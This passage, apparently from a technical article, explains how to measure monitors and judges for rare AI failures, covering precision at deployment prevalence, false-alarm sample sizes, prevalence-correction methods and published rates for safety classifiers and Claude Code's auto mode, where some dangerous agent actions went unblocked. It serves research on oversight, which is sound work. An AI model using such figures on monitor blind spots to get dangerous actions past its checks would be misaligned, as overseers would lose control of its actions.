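| | AUC | Precision-recall area, balanced | Precision-recall area, deployment | Failures in the top 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 600 |
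| Monitor B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0 |

B has the higher AUC, but it ranks 49,950 non-failures above its first failure. It is the better monitor only for a team that can read about 50,000 conversations.

Researchers disagree about whether to report the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve for rare outcomes. Supporters of the precision-recall curve point to cases like this one, where most of the ROC curve covers false-alarm rates too high for any team to accept, yet the AUC counts that part fully. Supporters of the ROC curve reply that its area can be compared across datasets, whereas random guessing gets a precision-recall area of 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.001 in deployment. They also object that the precision-recall area mostly rewards getting the highest scores right. If monitor A's 600 easy catches are blatant failures and the 400 it scatters are subtle ones, its area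 of 0.60 doesn't show that it can't detect the subtle kind.

Once the prevalence is fixed, each point on one curve determines a point on the other, so the two curves contain the same information. The disagreement is about reducing a curve to a single number. Axelsson kept the ROC curve but cut off its horizontal axis, at a false-alarm rate of 5% in one plot and 0.01% in another, to show only the usable part. A developer can also focus on the usable part by reporting the sensitivity at a false-alarm rate she can tolerate, along with the precision at a stated prevalence.

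### Redrawing the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve from an enriched test set can be converted to any prevalence if the developer drew her test cases at random within each class:

1. At each cutoff, count the flagged failures and the flagged non-failures.
2. Multiply the flagged non-failures by k, the sample odds of failure divided by the deployment odds. In the running example, k is 999.
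3. Divide the flagged failures by the sum of the flagged failures and the result of step 2.
4. Plot this precision against the unchanged sensitivity.

At the flagger's cutoff, the test set has 900 flagged failures and 10 flagged non-failures, so the new precision is 900/(900 + 9,990), or 8.3%. For the monitor with bell-shaped scores, four points on the curve move like this:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
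|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.015% | 99.97% | 97% | 76% |
| 70% | 0.10% | 99.9% | 87% | 41% |
| 90% | 1% | 98.9% | 48% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 10% | 90.8% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Changing the prevalence moves points on a precision-recall curve only up or down, so a monitor with higher precision than another at the same sensitivity keeps that advantage at every prevalence. But the ranking of monitors by area under the curve can change, and so can the best cutoff. On the balanced set, the cutoff with the highest F1 catches about 97% of failures and flags 3.7% of non-failures. In deployment, it would flag about 38,000 conversations with a precision of 2.5%. The cutoff with the highest F1 at deployment prevalence catches only about 55% of failures, but its precision is roughly 70%.

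Precision converted to a fixed reference prevalence is sometimes called calibrated precision, though the term is unrelated to whether the monitor's probabilities are calibrated. It allows fair comparison of monitors tested on samples with different shares of failures, and the same multiplier k gives an adjusted F1. Both figures describe deployment only if the reference is the deployment prevalence, which has to be estimated separately. If the true prevalence is half the assumed one, the flagger's precision is 4.3% instead of 8.3%.

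### How many non-failures a test set needs

The multiplier k also multiplies sampling error. At the cutoff with 50% sensitivity, the expected number of false alarms among 1,000 non-failures is only 0.15. Usually there are none, and the redrawn curve shows a precision of 100%, when the true value is 76%. If there is one, the curve shows 33%.

Finding no false alarms at all is weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, zero false alarms among 1,000 non-failures still allows a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. That could mean 2,997 false alarms in deployment, and with 900 real ones the precision would be 23%. The number of non-failures determines how much a clean result is worth:

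| Non-failures tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Lowest plausible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 97% |

(The bounds hold with 95% confidence and assume that sensitivity is exactly 90%.)

The first row matches a published result. *Parallax* (2026) tests a system for blocking unsafe actions by AI agents. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0% because the default configuration blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. A stricter configuration blocked 18 of the same 50.

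A monitor can also avoid false alarms by hardly ever flagging anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the automatic quality check on a food-ordering chatbot. The check failed none of 100 test conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the absence of false alarms was not evidence of precision.

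Ten false alarms among 1,000 non-failures give only a rough estimate of precision. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the flagger's precision could be anywhere from 5% to 16%. Sensitivity has a standard error of only one percentage point in the same test, which barely affects the precision estimate. A developer with 1,000 failures should therefore spend most of her remaining budget on more non-failures.

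This requires relatively few labels, because she only has to review the conversations the monitor flags. If she runs it on 100,000 ordinary conversations, it will flag about 1,090, of which about 1,000 will be false alarms. The other 98,910 need no labels, because the number of failures among them, though unknown, is too small to affect the false-alarm rate noticeably. The same review also directly measures precision at the actual prevalence.

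She can't skip the review and treat all ordinary conversations as non-failures. If the monitor's actual false-alarm rate is 0.01%, it will flag about 10 non-failures and 90 real failures in those 100,000 conversations. Counting all of these flags as false alarms would make the rate look ten times too high.

### Which non-failures to include

The formula requires the non-failures in the test set to resemble those in deployment. Developers often fill test sets with hard negatives, harmless cases that look like failures, because they are the most useful for finding a monitor's weaknesses, but these cases overstate the false-alarm rate. Easy negatives, such as small talk or texts written by the same language model that wrote the training data, understate it.

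Axelsson suspected the second error in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for the US military. The detectors missed many more attacks when the attacks were new, but their false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson attributed this to the test changing the attacks but not the ordinary background traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless behavior.

Hard cases should still count toward the false-alarm rate, weighted by their share of traffic. Suppose chemistry conversations make up 1% of traffic and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them, compared with 0.05% of other non-failures. The overall false-alarm rate is then about 0.15%, and two-thirds of the false alarms come from chemistry. The measured rate would be 10% on a test set of only chemistry conversations and 0.05% on a test set with none. To estimate the overall rate, the developer can oversample chemistry and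 then weight each topic's false-alarm rate by its share of traffic.

### Published rates on real traffic and on test sets

False alarm rates can be far higher on test questions than in production, as they were for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block attempts to get help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives false positive rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on questions from GPQA, a much harder science test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.38% for the same system on production traffic. A developer who took the GPQA rate as typical would expect about 260,000 false alarms per million conversations, but the system refused only about 3,800 per million, including any correct refusals.

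Cunningham and colleagues set the cutoffs of later versions so that they flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. These harmless-looking conversations were closer to deployment than chemistry exams, but still not the same:

| System | Rate on test data | Rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) | 1.50% on MMLU chemistry, 26.05% on GPQA chemistry | 0.38% |
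| Previous design, retested by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.038% |

The figures for real traffic are flag rates, which count real failures as well as false alarms. Precision equals π × sensitivity divided by the flag rate, so for a given prevalence π, the flag rate limits precision but does not determine it. The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper refused 0.05% of queries. If 1 in 100,000 queries were truly harmful, its precision would be at most 2%. That may be acceptable for a system that blocks answers, because it affects only 1 in 2,000 queries. For human reviewers, at least 49 false alarms for each truly harmful query would be a serious burden.

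#### Two stages in a coding agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives separate figures for false alarms and misses. Auto mode checks the actions of Claude Code, a coding agent, in two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reasons step by step about only those.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attacks |
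|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage more than doubled the misses but cut false alarms about twentyfold. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, an assumption made here for illustration, precision would rise from 1.1% to 17%. The miss rate was also 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number". The synthetic attacks would have suggested a miss rate a third as high. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

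A false alarm also does less harm here than in a review queue, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But false alarms add up over a session. If each check independently had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would include at least one. Axelsson raised the same issue for intrusion detection, where the rates depend on how much activity counts as one event. A developer should therefore use the same unit, such as an action, a conversation or a user, for both prevalence and the false-alarm rate.

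An outside stress test found much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a test on 128 scenarios that varied how clearly the user had authorized an action and how much damage it could do. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 safe actions (19.8%) and 27 of 142 dangerous ones (19.0%), so a blocked action was about as likely to be dangerous as an allowed one. Precision was 55% only because 56% of the actions were dangerous. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without running the classifier, but the result was similar among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, where auto mode blocked 31.9% of safe actions and 29.7% of dangerous ones.

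#### Precision without a prevalence

A published precision is hard to use without the test set's class mix. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% for a monitor that looks for dangerous biology content, tested on deliberately challenging examples. It doesn't report what share of those examples were dangerous. If half were, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of 46%. If a tenth were, they imply 5%. At a deployment prevalence of 0.1%, the precision would be 0.2% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, and neither estimate would be reliable because the examples were chosen to be difficult. Reporting the false-alarm rate would have removed the uncertainty about the class mix, and testing on ordinary biology conversations would have removed the uncertainty caused by using difficult examples.

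Alarm volume on real traffic can be far lower than any of these test results suggest. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, over tens of millions of sessions. That is at most 1 in 10,000 sessions, or about seven alerts a day, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. OpenAI also said the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own. This measures sensitivity only on failures that people noticed, and does not show how many subtle ones both the employees and the monitor missed.

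## Estimating how common failures are in deployment

Prior correction, class weights and the precision formula all require the deployment prevalence π, which developers rarely know. Running a monitor over real traffic and counting its flags can greatly overestimate π, because the count includes false positives. In the running example, the true rate is 0.1%, but the flagger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 10,890 of the million conversations, or 1.089%.

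Counting flags gives the right failure rate only if false alarms equal misses, which for this flagger happens at a prevalence of 9.1%. Counting overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones, and it would give about 1% even if the system never failed.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "quantification" for estimating class shares without labelling every case. They and epidemiologists have developed several corrections, which differ mostly in their assumptions about the labelled cases.

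### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the classic correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Machine-learning researchers know it as the adjusted count. If p is the share of conversations that the monitor flags, then

p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator is the observed flag rate minus the flag rate expected if there were no failures. The denominator is the probability of flagging a failure minus the probability of flagging a non-failure. In the example, the formula gives 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%.

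The correction works perfectly here because the example uses the true error rates. With slightly wrong ones, it can fail badly:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.18% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of 10 points in sensitivity barely changes it. False alarms make up 92% of the flags, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers, the flag rate and the false-alarm rate.

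#### Intervals

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate when the error rates come from labelled data:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + π² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where n is the number of deployment conversations, m₀ the number of labelled non-failures and m₁ the number of labelled failures. With a million conversations and 1,000 labelled cases of each class, the three terms contribute very unequally. On their own, they would give standard errors of 0.012 percentage points from the flag count, 0.35 points from specificity and 0.001 points from sensitivity.

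For the interval itself, Lee and colleagues use a method that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014:

1. Add about two flagged and two unflagged cases to the deployment count. Add one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the two labelled sets. (This keeps the interval from collapsing when a small sample contains no errors.)
2. Recompute the estimate and its variance from the adjusted numbers.
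3. Shift the center slightly, to allow for the uncertain error rates, and go 1.96 standard errors to each side.
4. Cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

With 1,000 labelled cases of each class, the 95% interval for the running example is 0% to 0.71%. Increasing the non-failures to 100,000 narrows it to 0.03% to 0.17%. A developer who labelled 100,000 random conversations and counted the failures would get an interval of about 0.08% to 0.12%.

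Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a labelling budget. The best number of non-failures per failure is roughly

(1/p − 1) × √[(1 − spec)/(1 − sens)],

which is 29 in the example. Their derivation assumes a nearly perfect monitor, whose flag rate is close to the true rate. Here the flag rate is 11 times too high, and minimizing the variance directly gives about 330 non-failures per failure. The choice hardly affects the interval, since either ratio spends almost the whole budget on non-failures. An enriched sample with equal classes, which is so useful for training, is a poor one for measuring prevalence.

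#### When counting labelled failures is better

Human labels can also estimate the failure rate without any monitor. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of a fixed number of labels on random cases, supposing that the monitor can score unlimited traffic for free. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the monitor helps only when failures are neither too rare nor too common:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Lowest prevalence at which the monitor helps |
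|---|---|
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.10% |

For rare failures, the monitor's error rate has to be about as low as the failure rate. The flagger in the running example has a much higher error rate, and its corrected estimate has about 13 times the variance of a plain count from the same labels.

### Several kinds of failure

The same calculation works for any number of classes. Saerens and colleagues already used this version as a baseline in 2002, and Lipton and colleagues popularized it in 2018 as black-box shift estimation, so called because it needs only the classifier's predictions and not its internals. Suppose a classifier sorts conversations into non-failures, harassment and fabricated searches, and labelled cases show how it treats each true class:

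| Predicted class | True non-failure | True harassment | True fabricated search | Share of deployment predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-failure | 99.0% | 8% | 30% | 98.913% |
| Harassment | 0.6% | 90% | 5% | 0.672% |
| Fabricated search | 0.4% | 2% | 65% | 0.414% |

Each row is an equation. If h and f are the unknown shares of harassment and fabricated searches, the second row gives

0.6% × (1 − h − f) + 90% × h + 5% × f = 0.672%,

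and the third row gives a similar equation. Solving the two together gives h = 0.08% and f = 0.02%. With only two classes, the method reduces to Rogan–Gladen.

Alexandari and colleagues describe the original version, which solves directly for each class's deployment share divided by its sample share. These ratios are the class weights from the running example, and the method then retrains the classifier with them. If sampling error makes a ratio negative, the method sets it to zero. A later version, regularized learning under label shift, adds a penalty to stabilize the solution.

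Errors in the table distort the estimate for the rarest class most. If the developer thinks the classifier mistakes 0.41% of non-failures for fabricated searches, but the true share is 0.40%, her estimate for fabricated searches drops from 0.020% to 0.005%. The method also fails if the classifier labels two classes, such as harassment and fabricated searches, in the same proportions, because no calculation could then separate their shares.

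### The EM algorithm

Counting flags discards the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99. The algorithm of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker uses the probabilities themselves. It is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique that alternates between guessing missing labels and updating an estimate based on those guesses:

1. Start with the sample prevalence ρ as the guess for deployment prevalence.
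2. Apply prior correction to every deployment conversation's output, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the flagger gives only two outputs and is perfectly calibrated on the balanced sample, so it assigns a failure probability of 98.9% to flagged conversations and 9.2% to the others. Starting from 50%, the estimates for the million deployment conversations are:

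| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated prevalence | 10.2% | 2.1% | 0.93% | 0.44% | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

The algorithm slowly reaches the right answer. Near the end, each pass removes only about 7% of the remaining error, because the flags provide little information about failures this rare. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.01 percentage points would return 0.16% after pass 14.

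Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the deployment data, which EM maximizes, has no local maximum below the global one. EM therefore converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate, and a developer can replace it with a faster standard optimizer.

Calibration is a bigger problem than speed. If the flagger's output for flagged conversations were 99.0% instead of 98.9%, the algorithm would settle at 0.20%, and at 98.8% it would settle at zero. Rogan–Gladen has the same fragility, because the output for a flagged conversation depends on the false-alarm rate. Recalibrating with a bias term for each class removes average errors but cannot guarantee accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point. Few developers have enough labelled non-failures to check an output that closely.

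### Matching score distributions

Another family of methods compares whole distributions of scores. The developer sorts scores into bins and records how failures and non-failures are spread across them in the labelled sample. She then looks for the mix of failures and non-failures that best reproduces the distribution of scores in deployment. Published versions differ mainly in how they measure the fit. One, HDy, uses the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

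Suppose the flagger's scores fall into three bins, where the top two together make up its flags:

| Score | Non-failures | Failures | Deployment | Mixture with 0.1% failures | Mixture with 0.2% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 98.911% | 98.911% | 98.822% |
| High | 0.99% | 40% | 1.029% | 1.029% | 1.068% |
| Very high | 0.01% | 50% | 0.060% | 0.060% | 0.110% |

If failures were twice as common, the high bin would grow by only 4%, but the very high bin would nearly double. Almost all the information about the failure rate is therefore in the very high bin, where false alarms are rare. Errors in the assumed false-alarm rate also distort the estimate less there. If the developer assumes that 0.02% of non-failures score very high, twice the true share, the estimate from that bin is still 0.08%.

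She could get most of this benefit from Rogan–Gladen with a stricter cutoff. Flagging only very high scores cuts sensitivity from 90% to 50%, but with 100,000 labelled non-failures and 1,000 labelled failures, the standard error falls from 0.037 to 0.009 percentage points. An older quantification method, T50, always uses the cutoff where sensitivity is 50%. Labelling the non-failures also takes little work, because reviewers only have to check the ordinary conversations that score very high, about 60 in every 100,000.

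Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, built a Bayesian version called Precise Quantifier. It estimates the two class patterns and the prevalence together, so its interval includes uncertainty from the labelled sample as well as from deployment. To test where to put the bin edges, they shifted all the classifier's log-odds upwards by as much as 5. Methods with equally wide bins became less accurate, and their intervals missed the true prevalence more often. Bins that each held the same number of labelled cases gave the same results whatever the shift. This matters for enriched samples because enrichment adds 6.9 to the log-odds in the running example.

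The method's default settings suit common classes better than rare ones. Before any data is added, the method gives equal weight to every possible distribution of cases over its eight bins, which amounts to adding one imaginary case to each bin. With 1,000 labelled non-failures, a bin that contains none of them is still estimated to hold about 0.1% of non-failures, as large as the failure rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

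Prediction-powered inference starts from a random labelled sample of deployment. The developer runs the monitor on all the traffic, labels a random part of it, and uses that part to measure how much the monitor overcounts:

estimate = flagged share in deployment − (flagged share among labelled cases − failure share among labelled cases).

In 10,000 random conversations, the flagger flags about 109 and reviewers find about 10 failures. The flagger therefore overcounts by 0.989 percentage points, and subtracting this from its flag rate of 1.089% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1%. The method doesn't require estimating sensitivity or specificity. Because it corrects an average, it also works for quantities such as harm ratings, where sensitivity has no meaning.

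With rare failures, this plain version does worse than ignoring the monitor. A tuned version multiplies the monitor's contribution by a number λ:

estimate = failure share among labelled cases + λ × (flagged share in deployment − flagged share among labelled cases).

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the monitor. The best λ is approximately the difference between the failure rates of flagged and unflagged conversations. In the example those rates are 8.3% and 0.01%, so λ is about 0.08. If the labelled sample has ten fewer flagged conversations than expected, it has probably missed about 0.8 of a failure, and the tuned method adds that much back.

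| Method, with 10,000 random labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Counting labelled failures only | 0.032 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.11 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.10 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.030 |

Tuning prevents the harm, but with this flagger it improves only slightly on simple counting. When failures are rare, tuning lowers the variance, relative to simple counting, by about the flagger's sensitivity times its precision, which here is 0.9 × 8.3%, or 7%. If the flagger's false-alarm rate were 0.01%, its precision would be 90% and the variance would fall by 81%.

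Labelling flagged conversations at a higher rate helps much more than labelling a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this kind of sampling, which divides the correction from each labelled case by that case's chance of being labelled. The weighted audit of flagged and unflagged conversations applies the same principle.

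#### What happens with an enriched sample

Prediction-powered inference fails if the labelled cases come from an enriched sample and are not weighted. In the balanced sample of 1,000 failures and 1,000 non-failures, 50% of cases are failures but the flagger flags 45.5%. The method therefore adds 4.5 points to the estimate, as if the flagger undercounted failures.

| Method | Random labelled sample | Balanced labelled sample |
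|---|---|---|
| Failure share among labelled cases | 0.1% | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failure rates of flagged and unflagged cases, applied to deployment | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.1% | 10.2% |

The third method multiplies the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations by the failure rates reviewers found in each group. The resulting estimate is wrong because enrichment changes those rates, as it changes precision. Enrichment doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator still works.

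### Which selection routes break which method

| Method | What has to match between labelled cases and deployment | Selection that satisfies it | Selection that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, black-box shift estimation | Sensitivity and specificity, or the full table of errors | Random within each class | Choosing by topic; keeping only confirmed flags; hard negatives; elicited failures |
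| EM | The look of cases within each class, plus calibrated outputs | Random within each class | The same, and any calibration error |
| Matching score distributions | The spread of scores within each class | Random within each class | The same as for Rogan–Gladen |
| Failure rates by flag | The chance of failure given the flag | Random within the flagged and unflagged groups | Enrichment by label |
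| Prediction-powered inference | Everything | Random from deployment, or known inclusion probabilities used as weights | Any unweighted enrichment |

The methods in the first three rows rely on prior shift, or on a weaker condition that applies only to the monitor's scores. Violating these assumptions can cause large errors in either direction. In the earlier example of blatant and subtle failures, if the developer measures the flagger's sensitivity only on blatant failures, Rogan–Gladen gives 0.055% instead of 0.1%. If she measures specificity on hard negatives and finds 90% instead of 99%, the estimate is −11%.

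Random samples from deployment meet the conditions in every row of the table but contain few failures. A developer can instead estimate sensitivity from a set enriched with failures and specificity from ordinary traffic. When failures are rare, errors in sensitivity affect the Rogan–Gladen estimate much less than errors in specificity, so she can accept some doubt about whether her failures are typical, but not about whether her non-failures are.

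### Comparisons on benchmarks

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with black-box shift estimation and its regularized version on three sets of small images and a set of retinal photographs. EM did best when they first calibrated the classifier with a bias term for each class. Calibration also improved the other two methods, but they generally did not outperform EM.

Igiraneza and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 12 methods on simulated data, laboratory data on whether HIV strains resist an antibody, product and film reviews, and three datasets from LeQua, a quantification competition held in 2022 and 2024. Their own method, Precise Quantifier, gave the narrowest intervals, with EM second, when the classifier discriminated well (an AUC of 0.86 or more) and the labelled sample was more than half the size of the test sample. EM was at least as precise on two of the review datasets,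 which had four test cases for every labelled one. EM had lower absolute error than Precise Quantifier on the reviews and LeQua data, and about the same on the HIV data.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that a newer method consistently beat EM on two of the image datasets. The method starts with the classifier's most confident predictions, which it treats as almost certainly right, then works through the less confident ones, updating the class shares after each. This assumption fails for a monitor trained on a sample enriched with failures, because an output of 0.99 can correspond to a 9% chance of failure in deployment.

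None of these tests comes close to a prevalence of 0.1%. Each LeQua test sample has 250 cases, with a class share that can lie anywhere from 0% to 100%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of that size would usually contain no failures. For most of their other data, Igiraneza and colleagues used 101 evenly spaced shares, of which only 0% and 1% are below 2%. The score is also a poor guide to rare classes. An average error of two percentage points would be respectable across the whole range, but at 0.1%, a method that always estimates zero has an error of only 0.1 points. The rankings show which methods make good use of limited labels for common classes, but not which method works well when there are many false alarms.

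### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the monitor, asking it to judge whether another model's reply was correct, harmful or better than an alternative. Two papers from 2026 recommend different corrections for such judges.

Lee and colleagues favor the Rogan–Gladen correction. They simulated a judge with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity on 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled ones. Ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, whereas the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. The corrected intervals for six models contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

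Chen and colleagues favor tuned prediction-powered inference. They prove that it is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen when the labelled cases are a random sample. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide for a judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity. They also used Chatbot Arena votes, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models and labelling a random 10% of 414 to 494 pairs:

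| Method | Average width of the 90% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, and two equivalent methods | 27 to 30 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were poor judges on this task. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing. By the standard formula, about 45 human votes alone give a 90% interval roughly 25 points wide, so using a judge seems to have added nothing, even with the best correction.

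The two papers disagree because they assume different sources of labels. Chen and colleagues assume a random labelled sample and leave changes in prevalence to future work. Lee and colleagues expect developers to reuse a labelled set built to study the judge's errors, where the share of correct answers may differ from the share in deployment. When they varied that share from 25% to 75% while holding true accuracy at 50%, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. A developer with an enriched sample therefore needs Rogan–Gladen, while one with a fresh random sample should use the tuned method. The choice matters less for rare failures than either paper suggests, because both corrections help little unless the judge's false alarms are about as rare as the failures. Chen and colleagues tested no prevalence below 10%.

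Model judges may improve enough for corrected estimates to beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and none reached that point, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini already did.

#### Sharing one calibration across models

Labelling is expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that this can reverse a comparison between models. If the judge's error rates differ between two models, reusing one set of rates adds a false difference to the comparison, and the correction magnifies it by dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

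In one of Fiedler's tests, two judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, this divisor was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Using a shared calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In a simulation with a true gap of five points, correcting with a shared calibration eventually did worse than using the raw judgments.

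Fiedler proposes checking the size of the divisor before trusting a corrected estimate. That check is not enough for rare failures. The running example's flagger has an excellent divisor of 0.89, but small changes in its specificity can still distort the estimate. If its specificity were 99.0% on one version of an assistant and 98.9% on the next, correcting both with the 99.0% figure would make an unchanged failure rate of 0.10% appear to rise to 0.21%.

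Crayton found larger differences than that within one study. The scorer that labelled unsupported claims about nonexistent cities, films and scientists had a false-positive rate of 2.6% after one kind of prompt and 33.3% after another, though each figure comes from fewer than 40 answers. By the scorer's labels, a prompt insisting that the invented thing existed raised unsupported claims by 11.3 points over a neutral prompt. After Crayton applied a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each prompt, the difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. When a second language model labelled every answer directly, the difference was 7.0 points. The correction moved the estimate in the right direction but was too imprecise to use.

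#### A judge that misses most defects

The usual danger with rare failures is overcounting them, but an automatic judge can also miss so many that it undercounts. In Zhang and colleagues' study of a food-ordering chatbot built by their own company, the judge caught two of nine recurring problems that human reviewers had confirmed. Pooled over several batches, it caught about 18% of confirmed problems.

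They used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate the true failure rate from such a judge's flags. If the judge flags 10% of conversations, has a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 45% to 56%. If its specificity is 95%, about a third of the flags are false alarms, and the true rate is 29% to 38%. Across both cases, the true rate is about three to six times the flagged rate.

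These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody measured the judge's specificity and the sensitivity figure is for recurring problems, not single conversations. The conversations were also simulated and overrepresented the long, complicated exchanges on which the check does worst, so the undercount is probably smaller on ordinary traffic.

The formula gives zero if specificity is perfect, and a negative number otherwise, for the batch in which the check flagged none of 100 conversations despite 23 confirmed defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from a judge that never flags. A known sensitivity would still allow an upper bound. If the check caught 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 would suggest that at most about 15% were defective. But if each of the 23 defects had independently had a 20% chance of being flagged, the chance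 of no flags would have been under 1%. The check's sensitivity in this batch was evidently close to zero, in which case zero flags are compatible with any defect rate.

The language model inside the check had detected many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, mostly orders that the chatbot had mishandled. The scoring form had no category for such errors, so nearly all of these notes went under "brand voice", and the rule for failing a conversation did not use the form. A developer whose check flags nothing should look for a discarded signal like this one, because a correction can work with any signal that varies.

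#### UK police logs

Correcting for a judge's errors can greatly change the estimate of how common a behaviour is, even when the behaviour is not very rare. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs*, Relins and Birks (2026) used a small language model to check 2,977 incident logs for signs of four kinds of vulnerability. The model labelled each passage five times, and the researchers sorted the results into no evidence, uncertain and strong evidence. They then reviewed 250 passages, chosen to cover all three labels.

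Relins and Birks apply the review results label by label. If reviewers rejected some share of the "uncertain" labels, the correction removes the same share of them throughout the logs. They repeated this 10,000 times, with a new random resample of the reviewed passages each time, to get intervals.

| Share of incidents with any evidence | Raw | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
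| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The estimate for homelessness, the rarest category, shrank most. Reviewers rejected 43 of the 50 passages that the model had labelled uncertain for homelessness. The model had tended to treat any mention of someone away from home, such as in a hotel or hospital, as a sign of homelessness.

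This method uses failure rates by flag and suits a sample chosen by the model's label. Its interval is too narrow for homelessness because reviewers found no missed cases among the 171 passages labelled "no evidence", so no resample contained one. By the rule of three, up to about 1.8% of such passages could contain missed evidence, which could add roughly 1.6 percentage points to an estimate of 2.9%. The reviewers could also see the model's label when they judged each passage, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

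### Developers' published rates

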